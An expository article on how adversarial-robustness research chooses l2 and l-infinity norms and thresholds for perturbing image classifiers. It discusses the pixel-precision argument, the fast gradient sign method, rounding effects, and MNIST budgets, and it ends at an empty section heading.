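# Choosing the norm and the threshold for adversarial perturbations of images: l2 and l-infinity, natural and near-binary images

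## What the norm and the threshold are for

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning classifier give a different answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for the changed inputs. They took randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects, labelled correctly, and altered the pixel values so slightly that the new photographs look like the old ones. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in their illustration an ostrich. The same procedure worked on handwritten digits.

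Researchers count this as a classifier error because the change has not altered the subject of the photograph, so the right answer is still the same. Szegedy and colleagues state as a general fact that imperceptibly tiny changes to an image do not normally alter its class. Nobody disputes this for the ostriches. Later work applies the same reasoning to larger changes, some of them plainly visible, where the premise needs support. For example, enough added ink will turn a 1 into a 7, and a classifier that then outputs "7" is correct.

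The true class of an image is the class that human observers would give it. To call a classifier's changed answer an error, we need a norm to measure the change to the image and a threshold below which we can trust that the true class stays the same.

### The valid region

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, set this out formally. Let x be an image, z another image of the same format, N a norm and η the threshold. The perturbation r is the difference z − x, taken value by value. The valid region around x is

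R(x) = { z : N(z − x) < η },

where η has to be small enough that we know beforehand that every image in R(x) has the true class of x. For a classifier f, the minimal perturbation at x has the size

Δ(x; f) = the smallest N(r) for which f answers differently on x + r than on x.

The classifier is "not robust at x" when Δ(x; f) ≤ η. (An image at a distance of exactly η lies on the edge of the region and not inside it, which makes no practical difference.)

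Suppose someone finds a perturbation r smaller than η that changes the classifier's answer. Then x + r lies in the valid region, so x and x + r have the same true class. The classifier gives them different classes, so it is wrong about at least one of them. It may be wrong only about x, in which case the perturbation has corrected a mistake. The definition allows this because it doesn't use true labels. Some papers, such as *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), instead measure the distance to a wrong answer, so an image that the classifier already misclassifies has a minimal perturbation of zero.

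The classifier f appears in the definition of Δ but not in that of R(x). As Fawzi and colleagues point out, the region depends on the dataset and not on any classifier, so only facts about images and the people who look at them can justify a threshold. In practice, a classifier is sometimes used to choose the perturbation size. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) raised the allowed perturbation from zero until an undefended classifier's accuracy fell below 0.01, and used the size at which this happened. The resulting values included 0.024 in l-infinity and 0.78 in l2. This is a sensible way to give attacks in different norms a similar strength, but it would be circular as a threshold in the sense of η, because the undefended classifier fails at that size by construction, whatever has happened to the images.

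The verdict is also more conclusive when a classifier fails than when it passes. If Δ(x; f) is larger than η, the classifier gives the same answer throughout the valid region, but many images outside the region may also share the true class of x. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel, which a person will hardly notice but which for most images is a large perturbation in any of the usual norms. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that passing a test with small norm-bounded changes does not show that a classifier will withstand realistic attacks, while failing it almost certainly shows that it will not.

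### The two norms on a four-pixel image

The two norms in widest use for images are l2 and l-infinity. Let each pixel value run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let r₁, …, r_d be the changes to the d values of an image. Then

l2 norm: ‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + … + r_d²)

l-infinity norm: ‖r‖∞ = the largest of |r₁|, …, |r_d|.

A grey pixel contributes one value, and a colour pixel contributes three, for red, green and blue. The l-infinity norm is also called the max norm.

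If every pixel of a four-pixel grey image brightens by 0.1, the l2 norm of the change is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 and the l-infinity norm is 0.1. If only one pixel brightens, by 0.2, the l2 norm is still 0.2 but the l-infinity norm doubles to 0.2. If that pixel brightens by only 0.1, the l-infinity norm is 0.1, as in the first case, but the l2 norm is halved to 0.1. An l-infinity limit therefore restricts the change to each pixel, however many pixels change, while an l2 limit restricts the sum of the squared changes, which can be concentrated in one pixel or spread over all of them.

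Fawzi and colleagues use four-pixel images in a toy problem that also shows what the threshold does. Each image contains one bright line, two pixels long, and the task is to tell vertical lines from horizontal ones. The images have a second, less visible difference: every pixel of a vertical image is slightly too bright, here by 0.05, and every pixel of a horizontal image is too dark by the same amount. A vertical line in the left column thus has the values 1.05 and 1.05 on the left and 0.05 and 0.05 on the right. (The offset pushes some values just outside the range from 0 to 1, which does not affect the argument.)

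Two classifiers solve this task without error. One is linear and adds up the brightness of the four pixels, and the other is quadratic and responds to the direction of the line. Darkening every pixel by 0.05, a perturbation of 0.1 in l2 and 0.05 in l-infinity, brings the linear classifier to the point where its answer changes. The image still shows a clean vertical line. The quadratic classifier reaches that point only when the lower left pixel has lost 0.5 and the upper right pixel has gained 0.5, which is about 0.71 in l2 and 0.5 in l-infinity. The image then has one bright corner, one dark corner and two grey ones, which is exactly halfway between a vertical and a horizontal line, so a person could not name its direction either.

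With an l2 threshold of 0.3, the linear classifier is not robust and the quadratic one is, which is what a person looking at the pictures would conclude. At 0.8, both fail, but the quadratic classifier fails because the region now includes pictures that are closer to a horizontal line than to a vertical one, and it classifies them correctly. At 0.05, both pass, so the test doesn't reveal that the linear classifier doesn't use the lines at all.

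A threshold that is too large also rewards classifiers for keeping their answer when they should change it. Fawzi and colleagues note that a classifier that gives every image the same answer is perfectly robust but useless. A less extreme classifier may still keep its answer when a perturbation changes an image's true class. Researchers call the resulting image an invariance-based adversarial example, and a search for changed answers will not find it.

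Results on real digits show how much can depend on the threshold. The usual summary of a test is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the worst perturbation found within some allowed size. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), an ordinary digit classifier with no defence had a robust accuracy of 91.9% for l-infinity perturbations up to 0.03, 74.6% up to 0.05 and 12.8% up to 0.09, under the strongest attack in the comparison. Someone who set η at 0.03 would think the classifier fairly sound, even though it fails on most digits at 0.09. If a digit keeps its true class under every change up to 0.09, those failures are real errors, and a test at 0.03 misses most of them.

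*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) presents a digit classifier and reports that most of the perturbations needed to fool it moved the digit strongly towards the perceptual boundary between the old class and the new one. If the threshold allowed perturbations that crossed this boundary, the classifier would be marked wrong for agreeing with human readers.

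### Seeing a change and changing the label

Papers often justify a threshold by calling the perturbations within it "imperceptible". This confuses whether people can see that the image has changed with whether they would now give it another label. People can easily see a grey haze over a handwritten 4, but they would still label it a 4.

In their list of what an attacker might be allowed to do, Gilmer and colleagues distinguish "indistinguishable" perturbations from "content-preserving" ones. An indistinguishable perturbation is one that a human cannot detect when comparing the result with the original. A content-preserving perturbation may be obvious, provided that the image still shows the same thing. For example, a pirate who streams a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate odd cropping or an added border as long as they can follow the fight.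 Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need complete indistinguishability, and reported finding no compelling case.

The valid region is defined by how people label images. People will not relabel an image because of a change they cannot see, except perhaps when the image is so ambiguous that the same person might label it differently on two viewings, so invisibility is good evidence that the true class is unchanged. Because visibility is poor evidence that the class has changed, a threshold set at the limit of what people can see is cautious and may be far smaller than necessary. Visible perturbations are grounds for objecting to a benchmark only if some of them also change the label people would give the image.

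Visibility is also hard to measure with a norm. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of images that all lie at the same l2 distance from one reference photograph, yet some look far more distorted than others. Whether someone notices a difference also depends on how long they look and how much they care to find one. Carlini and Wagner built attacks for several norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They conclude that none of these norms is a perfect measure of similarity as people perceive it, and they decline to say which is best.

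### Common budgets and how to convert them

Most of the evidence on thresholds comes from three datasets. MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels each. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet has larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers commonly reduce them to 224 × 224 pixels before classification.

Researchers have customary budgets for each dataset. A budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that a test or an attack allows. It can be chosen freely, unlike the threshold η, which is a claim about true classes and may be wrong. A test measures errors only if its budget does not exceed a correct threshold.

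The customary l-infinity threshold for MNIST is 0.3. RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by robust accuracy, uses 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet. The fractions come from the 8-bit format, which stores each value in steps of 1/255, and one argument for small l-infinity thresholds is based on the size of that step. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) say in *RobustBench* that they adopted thresholds established in the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same, but they do not test whether it does. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) still describes 8/255 as common for natural images such as those of CIFAR-10, but uses 4/255 for most of its medical images.

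Budgets in different norms cannot be compared as they stand. For every perturbation of an image with d values,

‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖r‖∞.

The two norms are equal when only one value changes. The l2 norm reaches its upper limit, √d times the l-infinity norm, when all values change by the same amount. Multiplying an l-infinity budget by √d therefore gives the largest l2 norm that a perturbation within that budget can have.

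| Dataset | Values per image (d) | √d | l-infinity budget | Largest l2 size within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 1.74 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 388 | 4/255 (about 0.016) | 6.1 |

A perturbation can reach these sizes on any image. A pixel value between 0 and 1 can always change by at least 0.5 in one direction, so every value can change by the full amount allowed without leaving that range.

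For CIFAR-10, neither the l-infinity budget nor the l2 budget of 0.5 is stricter overall, because each allows some perturbations that the other forbids. The l-infinity budget allows perturbations with an l2 size of up to 1.74, about three and a half times the l2 budget. The l2 budget allows a single value to change by 0.5, which is half its range and sixteen times what the l-infinity budget permits. If a perturbation of l2 size 0.5 is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, each value changes by about 0.009, or 2.3 steps of 1/255.

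The conversion matters whenever someone tests a claim. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence claimed to be robust to l2 perturbations of up to 1.5, and point out that an adversarial example with an l-infinity norm below 0.1 does not refute that claim. On an MNIST digit, such a perturbation can have an l2 norm of up to 2.8, well above the claimed limit.

Croce and colleagues apply an l-infinity limit of 4/255 to every ImageNet classifier, whatever its input resolution, because such a limit constrains each value separately. However, the largest l2 norm this limit allows grows with the number of values in the image. At 299 × 299 pixels it is about 8.1, a third more than at 224 × 224.

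### Distortion without a threshold

Szegedy and colleagues used the l2 norm. For an image x and a wrong label chosen in advance, they looked for the perturbation r with the smallest ‖r‖₂ that made the classifier give that label to x + r, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. This problem can't be solved exactly for neural networks, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's loss on the wrong label, and searched for the smallest weight on size at which the label changed. Any such search can miss the smallest perturbation, so it gives an upper bound on the distance. The verdict "not robust" is still correct when the perturbation found is smaller than η, because the minimal one must be smaller than η too.

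"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measures distortion as √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n), the root mean square of the changes, where x′ is the changed image and n = 784 is the number of pixels in a digit. Multiplying by √n = 28 gives the l2 norm. The average distortion needed to bring accuracy on MNIST to zero ranged from 0.058 for a small neural network to 0.14 for a linear classifier with a very strong penalty on its weights, or from 1.6 to 3.9 in l2. The linear classifier was the hardest to fool and also the least accurate, misclassifying 20% of the test digits, compared with 1.64% for the network.

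They never derived a size below which a digit keeps its true class. They relied on how the examples looked, describing them as hard to tell from the originals. Fawzi and colleagues noticed the missing threshold and infer from the reported figures that a distortion of up to about 0.1 was considered small enough, which is an l2 size of 2.8 for a digit. They derived their own threshold from the distances between images of different classes.

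A comparison with random noise in the same experiments cannot fill the gap, because classifiers are no guide to the valid region. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was larger than most of the tailored perturbations, yet the six classifiers misclassified between 0% and 18.3% of the noisy digits, against 100% of the digits altered to fool them. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters to a classifier at least as much as its size. With a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but accuracy was still 51%, which shows that a classifier's answers can differ greatly from what people can read.

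Averaging over pixels can even reverse which of two perturbations appears larger. For the ostrich photographs, Szegedy and colleagues gave an average distortion of 0.006508, about a ninth of the smallest figure for digits. If they used the same formula and pixel scale, and if AlexNet received images of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, the l2 size was about 2.5, more than the 1.6 for digits.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), whose algorithm searches for minimal l2 perturbations, instead divides the size of each perturbation by the l2 norm of the image, so the same change counts for less on a bright image than on a dark one. The pixel scale also varies between papers. Carlini and Wagner note that turning one grey pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of 1.0 in their figures, not 255. They also call the l2 distance "root-mean-square", although the two differ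 by a factor of √d.

Suppose someone changes a digit with an l2 norm of 10 by an l2 distance of 1. Different papers could report the size of this change as 1, as 0.036 after averaging over pixels, as 0.1 relative to the image's norm, or as 255 on the 8-bit scale.

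## The argument from pixel precision

A year after the paper by Szegedy and colleagues, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a reason for a specific threshold, and the same reason determines the norm.

If every element of a perturbation is smaller than the 8-bit step of 1/255, the camera or the file format would have thrown the perturbation away. It is then not rational for a classifier to respond differently to x and to x + r. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that, for problems with well-separated classes, a classifier should give both images the same class whenever ‖r‖∞ < η, where η is small enough for the sensor or the storage to discard. (They write ε for this limit and η for the perturbation itself.)

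The l-infinity norm comes from the words "every element", and the number comes from the file format.

Fawzi and colleagues restate the argument as a claim that a perturbation below the precision of the pixels is guaranteed not to change the true class. This follows if the two images end up as the same file, since a person can't give one file two different labels.

### How small changes add up in a linear score

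Goodfellow and colleagues then used the l-infinity norm to explain why adversarial examples exist. They start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds the results to get a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and compares the score with a cutoff. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r.

Suppose no value may change by more than η. Each term wᵢrᵢ is largest when rᵢ has the full size η and the same sign as wᵢ. The perturbation that raises the score most is therefore r = η sign(w), and it shifts the score by

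η × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = η‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the l1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, this is ηmd.

Under an l2 limit of η, the perturbation that causes the largest shift changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. This perturbation is r = ηw/‖w‖₂, and the shift is η‖w‖₂. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, under a limit in the l_p norm, the largest shift is proportional to the l_q norm of the weights, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The l_q norm is the dual norm of l_p. For a neural network, the rule holds approximately for small perturbations, with the gradient of the loss in place of w.

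Suppose a linear score gives each of a digit's 784 pixels a weight of 0.01, so that ‖w‖₁ = 7.84 and ‖w‖₂ = 0.28. If one pixel brightens by a step of 1/255, the score rises by about 0.00004. If all 784 pixels brighten by one step, the score rises by 0.031, although the l-infinity norm of the perturbation is the same. If every pixel instead moves one step up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.0011. An l2 limit of 1/255 also caps the shift at 0.0011, because it allows only a very small change per pixel when all of them change.

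A test in l2 is also much harder on a classifier that relies on few pixels. Suppose a second classifier puts a weight of 7.84 on one pixel and ignores the rest. The l1 norm of its weights is still 7.84, so an l-infinity limit of one step allows the same shift of 0.031 as before. Changing all 784 pixels by one step has an l2 size of 28/255, or 0.11. With that as the l2 limit, the first classifier's score can again move by 0.031, but the second classifier's score can move by 0.86, because the whole perturbation can go into its one pixel.

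Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the l-infinity norm of a perturbation does not grow with the number of pixels, but the shift ηmd does, so many tiny changes can add up to one large change in the score. They call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking picture. A linear classifier responds to whatever lines up with its weights, even when the image contains much stronger signals.

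### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Engineers choose components that behave linearly over much of their range because networks built from them are easier to train. One example is the rectified linear unit, which passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

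This led to an attack that needs only one gradient. Let J be the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Its gradient with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

r = ε sign(∇ₓJ).

For a linear classifier such as logistic regression, this is exactly the most damaging perturbation within the l-infinity budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell MNIST 3s from 7s, and the perturbation raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used a budget of 0.25, which they justified separately on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly black-and-white.

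Random changes of the same size are much weaker. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether noise could prepare a network for the attack by training digit classifiers on images with ε randomly added or subtracted at every pixel. These classifiers still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for classifiers trained without noise. Training on fast gradient sign examples lowered the error to 17.9%. These results fit the arithmetic above, since random signs mostly cancel in a sum.

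The demonstration closest to the precision argument uses GoogLeNet, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues changed its classification of a photograph by using a perturbation of size ε = 0.007. They describe this as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit encoding after GoogLeNet converts pixel values to real numbers. One step of that encoding would be about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, so GoogLeNet must have used a wider scale. On a scale from −1 to 1, for instance, one step is 2/255, or about 0.0078.

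The change is not visible in the picture. If the photograph had 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, changing every value by one step would give a perturbation with an l2 size of about 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 1. One photograph is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also notes that evaluations sometimes find adversarial examples in which no value differs from the original by more than one step.

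### What rounding removes

The precision argument covers only changes that storage discards. The GoogLeNet perturbation is slightly too large to qualify, because it shifts pixel values by a whole step, which storage preserves.

If a perturbation raises a pixel's stored value from 100 to 100.4, rounding to the nearest integer returns it to 100. A rise to 100.6 is rounded up to 101, and a rise to 101 is left unchanged. Rounding to the nearest level is therefore certain to remove a perturbation only if it changes every pixel value by less than half the pixel precision, or 1/510 of the range. The classifier then receives the original image.

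*DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that use other conventions, either dropping the digits after the decimal point or always rounding up to the next integer. With truncation, a rise of 0.9 of a step disappears, while a fall of 0.1 turns 100 into 99.9 and then into 99, so a change far below the precision becomes a full step.

*Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) applies the half-step rule as a defence. Its experiments include classifiers whose inputs are all 0 or 1, so a step is 1 and rounding removes every perturbation below 0.5. With rounding, the classifiers kept exactly their ordinary accuracy under the fast gradient sign method up to ε = 0.3, and accuracy dropped sharply at 0.5. Without rounding, the same kind of classifier could lose much of its accuracy at budgets where the rounded version lost none. The rounding would have protected any other classifier equally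 well.

The same reasoning applies to 8-bit photographs, with a consequence that Goodfellow and colleagues do not mention. If η is half a step, the valid region around a stored image contains no other 8-bit image, so every classifier that reads 8-bit files counts as robust, however poor it is. A classifier can fail at this threshold only if someone feeds unrounded numbers straight into the network, as researchers often do. Taken strictly, the precision argument therefore gives a threshold that is certainly correct but can't be used to find errors in a classifier that reads files.

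To reveal one, η has to be at least a full step, which makes a different file. People will almost certainly still give an ordinary photograph the same label after such a change. That expectation rests on how people see and label pictures. The argument from pixel precision no longer supports it, because the file now records the change.

A pattern of one-step changes can carry a lot of information. Someone could take a uniform grey image in which every pixel is 128, set the pixels of a written word to 129, and recover the word with a simple program. The brightness offset in the toy problem of Fawzi and colleagues can also be arbitrarily small and still separate the two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming "well-separated classes". This assumption is reasonable for photographs of animals, but it has to come from knowledge of the task, because it can't be inferred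 from the number of bits per pixel.

Storage also doesn't always discard a change smaller than one step if the change happens before the image is stored. If the light in a scene increases by a tenth of a step, about one pixel in ten crosses a rounding boundary and moves up by a whole step, because the true brightnesses fall anywhere between the stored levels. The average of the stored values therefore rises by about a tenth of a step. Goodfellow and colleagues write that digital images discard all information below 1/255 of the range. This is true of a single pixel but too strong for a pattern across many pixels, which can preserve a smaller change.

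The precision argument supports an l-infinity threshold near 1/255, but only with some help from the assumption about well-separated classes. Larger thresholds may well be correct, but they need a different justification. The customary 8/255 for CIFAR-10 lets most stored values move to any of 17 levels, and the 0.25 used on digits is nearly 64 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with ε = 0.1 and reported an error rate of 87.15%, using images preprocessed so that the values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. If the preprocessing only rescaled the values, 0.1 was more than one step unless the original values had a standard deviation of about five steps or less.

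The precision argument also makes the threshold depend on the file format, which is strange. According to Zhu and colleagues, JPEG and BMP typically use 8 bits for each colour value, PNG uses 8 or 16, raw camera files use 12 or 14, and TIFF and OpenEXR can store floating-point numbers. A 16-bit step is 257 times smaller than an 8-bit step, so the same cat photograph saved with 8 bits and with 16 would have two thresholds that differ by that factor, even though people would give both images the same label.

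### Attacks that fail after rounding

Most attacks work with real numbers, so their results must be rounded before they can be saved as ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner treated pixel values as continuous during the search for a perturbation, then rounded the result. They found that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, which moves each value by about 25 steps, but they could not ignore it for their own attacks, which make much smaller changes. When rounding spoiled an attack, they repaired it by searching nearby integer images, changing one pixel at a time.

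Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, measured how much is lost without such care. They analysed 35 published methods and judged that rounding could affect 29 of them. They then ran 20 public tools with default settings and checked the results before and after conversion to integers. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. These are some of the success rates:

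| Attack | Images | Before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |
| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| The search introduced by Szegedy and colleagues | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
| Basic iterative method | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.3 | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |

The comparison is rough because the ImageNet tests used 100 photographs and the tools attacked different networks. Bu and colleagues warn that comparing the tools may be unfair. The 10% figure for Carlini and Wagner's attack also comes from a version without the repair step. When Bu and colleagues tested a version with that step on digits, many more of the attacks survived, with no increase in distortion.

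The three attacks that lost successes did so because they look for small perturbations. They stop just beyond the point where the classifier's answer changes, so rounding can push the image back. The basic iterative method repeats the fast gradient sign method in small moves, and in its original form each move is a whole number of 8-bit steps, so there is nothing to round. Bu and colleagues also ran it in a software package that can finish by searching for the exact point where the answer changes. With that search on, rounding undid 90% of its successes.

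The fast gradient sign method shows a tiny loss because a budget of 0.3 is 76.5 steps of 1/255. When Bu and colleagues set the budget to 76/255, a whole number of steps, the difference between the two success rates disappeared.

*Walking on the Edge* (2019) also found that the effect of rounding depends on the size of the perturbation. Rounding made almost no difference to attacks with large distortions, especially on MNIST, but on ImageNet it noticeably affected the attacks that found the smallest perturbations. Part of the reason is that ImageNet images have more values, so a perturbation of a given l2 size can be spread into smaller changes. Rounding removes an evenly spread perturbation if each change is below half a step. This happens up to an l2 size of about 0.055 on an MNIST digit, 0.11 on a CIFAR-10 image, and 0.76 on an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. But a one-step change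 to a single value survives on all of them, and its l2 size is only 0.004. Rounding therefore gives no useful l2 threshold, because whether a perturbation survives depends on the size of the change to each value, which the l-infinity norm limits.

An attacker who writes the file can choose the integers, so a classifier may not be robust to one-step changes even when rounding destroys an attack. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats the choice of integers as an optimisation problem. In its simplest version, each value can be rounded down or up, and the attacker looks for a good file among the 2^d possible for an image with d values. A change of 0.3 of a step can then become a whole step where that helps the attack and zero elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues use the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down. They tested this with fourteen attack methods and ten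 networks, and report that it preserved the attacks better than rounding to the nearest integer, truncating or always rounding up.

These results matter most for reports of minimal perturbations. A minimal l-infinity perturbation of 0.001 on the scale from 0 to 1 applies to a network that accepts real numbers. If the same network receives 8-bit images, the smallest possible perturbation is 1/255, about four times as large, and researchers must test separately whether changing pixels by at most one step fools the network. Bu and colleagues recommend measuring success rates on integer images for this reason.

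### Whether more pixels make the problem worse

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) call the choice of the l-infinity norm "reasonable but arbitrary". They object that the norm ignores how many pixels change, although a person would judge a change to one corner pixel to be smaller than the same change to every pixel. They suggest that l1 or l2 might suit human observers better, and use l2 in their own work.

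This objection applies only where the precision argument no longer does. Changes smaller than half a step disappear, however many pixels they affect. For changes of one step or more, the number of pixels affects what people can see, and the precision of a pixel has no bearing on that. Tanay and Griffin regard the choice of norm as a technical point of little practical importance, apart from its effect on the direction in which an attack moves. That may be true for their purpose of explaining adversarial examples, but anyone who needs a threshold has to choose a norm.

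They object mainly to the claim that small changes add up in large images. The shift w·r grows in proportion to the number of pixels, but so does the score w·x, as long as the weights and the pixel values keep the same distributions. The ratio between them therefore stays constant. If an image has fifty times as many pixels, the perturbation moves the score fifty times as far, but the score also starts fifty times as far from zero.

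To test this, Tanay and Griffin took the task of telling 3s from 7s and enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, adding a little noise at both sizes. They trained a linear classifier, a support vector machine, on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. They needed an l2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large size to make the classifiers misclassify 99% of the test digits. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, these are 0.164 and 0.155, so the typical change to a pixel was almost the same. The altered digits also looked alike at both sizes, although the larger ones had 51 times as many pixels.

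Enlarging a digit by interpolation, however, adds pixels without adding detail, while a real photograph at higher resolution contains fine structure that a classifier can learn to use. The experiment shows that more pixels alone are not enough to make a linear classifier fragile, but it does not show whether networks trained on large photographs are more fragile than networks trained on small ones.

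Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that, for neural networks, the l-infinity shift grows relative to the score, but more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues predicted. Before training, engineers give a network random weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d, which keeps the scores in the same range whatever the size of the input. The shift is then proportional to d × 1/√d = √d. Going from 784 to 40,000 pixels would multiply it by about seven.

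The two results can both be right, because they concern different weights. Random weights have random signs, so most of the terms in w·x cancel, while the attacker picks signs that make all the terms in w·r add up. In Tanay and Griffin's classifier, the weights form a smooth picture that resembles an average 3 minus an average 7 and lines up with real digits, so the terms in w·x add up as well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the growth with image size persisted after training, but weakened and eventually vanished as they penalised large gradients more strongly. Tanay and Griffin's classifier also had a strong penalty on its weights, and they note that a weaker one would have given fewer errors on ordinary digits.

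Tanay and Griffin also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the noise and to give every pixel on the right about the same weight. Its answer changes when every pixel on the right has moved halfway to the other colour, a perturbation of 0.5 in l-infinity and about 35 in l2. The right half is then mid-grey, and a person couldn't say which class the image belongs to either. The effect of a one-step perturbation adds up over 5,000 pixels, but so does the difference between the classes, so the perturbation covers less than a hundredth of the distance needed to change the answer.

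### How linear a network is near an image

The linear explanation could be wrong about neural networks even if the precision argument is right about thresholds, because the valid region does not depend on the classifier. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A network built from rectified linear units divides the space of possible images into many regions and follows a different linear formula in each. Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one region into another.

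If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its fast gradient sign version would lie in the same linear region. Sotoudeh and Thakur found many boundaries between them. For an ordinary MNIST network, they also compared the line towards the adversarial image with a line in a random direction. The adversarial line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance in the median case (interquartile range 0.99 to 1.76), but in roughly a quarter of cases it crossed no more than the random line.

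Crossing many regions would matter little if the formulas in them were nearly the same. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the original image, which the fast gradient sign method uses, with the gradients along the line. The average error was above 250%, so the starting gradient poorly predicted the network's behaviour further along.

This is hard to fully reconcile with the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in which predictions from the gradient at the original image closely matched the damage attacks did. The reason may be that they averaged the increase in loss over many images, where individual errors can cancel, while Sotoudeh and Thakur measured the gradient along each line. The fast gradient sign method can also succeed when the gradient predicts the exact loss poorly, because it uses only the signs of the gradient's components and works if enough of them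 are right.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations crossed up to five times fewer regions than ordinary networks for the same change in the image. The robust networks were therefore more linear, which is some evidence against the idea that networks fail because they are too linear. But this is what we would expect from the formula η‖w‖₁ if robust training also makes the gradients small, because a perfectly linear score with small weights barely changes under a one-step perturbation.

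## Near-binary images and the large l-infinity threshold

Pixel precision justifies an l-infinity threshold of only about 1/255, but researchers test digit classifiers with l-infinity perturbations of 0.1 to 0.3. The usual reason for believing that a digit keeps its true class under these larger changes is that MNIST images are near-binary, meaning that almost every pixel is close to black or white.

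### Ink or no ink

Goodfellow and colleagues gave this argument in a footnote to their digit experiments. They concede that MNIST contains some values between 0 and 1, but call the images "essentially binary" because each pixel roughly encodes "ink" (1, shown as white) or "no ink" (0, shown as black). They argue that a classifier can therefore be expected to handle perturbations "within a range of width 0.5", which corresponds to a budget of 0.25 because each pixel can move by that much in either direction. They add that people can read the perturbed images without difficulty.

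The argument extends the reasoning about pixel precision. If a pixel carries only one bit of information, its two levels are 1 apart, and half a step is 0.5 instead of the 1/510 for an 8-bit pixel. A change of 0.25 is then too small to matter, although an 8-bit file stores it in full. But the change remains unless someone rounds the image, so the footnote also depends on its claim about human readers, for which Goodfellow and colleagues report no experiment.

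With this budget, the fast gradient sign method made a softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the MNIST test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. (A softmax classifier computes one linear score per class and converts the scores into probabilities.) The neural network that misclassified 89.4% of the digits had an average confidence of 97.6%. These 2014 figures are for undefended classifiers, and the misclassifications count as errors only if the digits were still readable.

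The usual MNIST threshold later became 0.3, which gives a range of width 0.6, more than the footnote defended. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give a more general reason for limiting the l-infinity norm. They want the set of allowed perturbations to capture how similar two images look, and they call the l-infinity limit a natural choice while leaving better measures of similarity to future research. This reason doesn't involve ink or imply a particular threshold.

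### What rounding can undo

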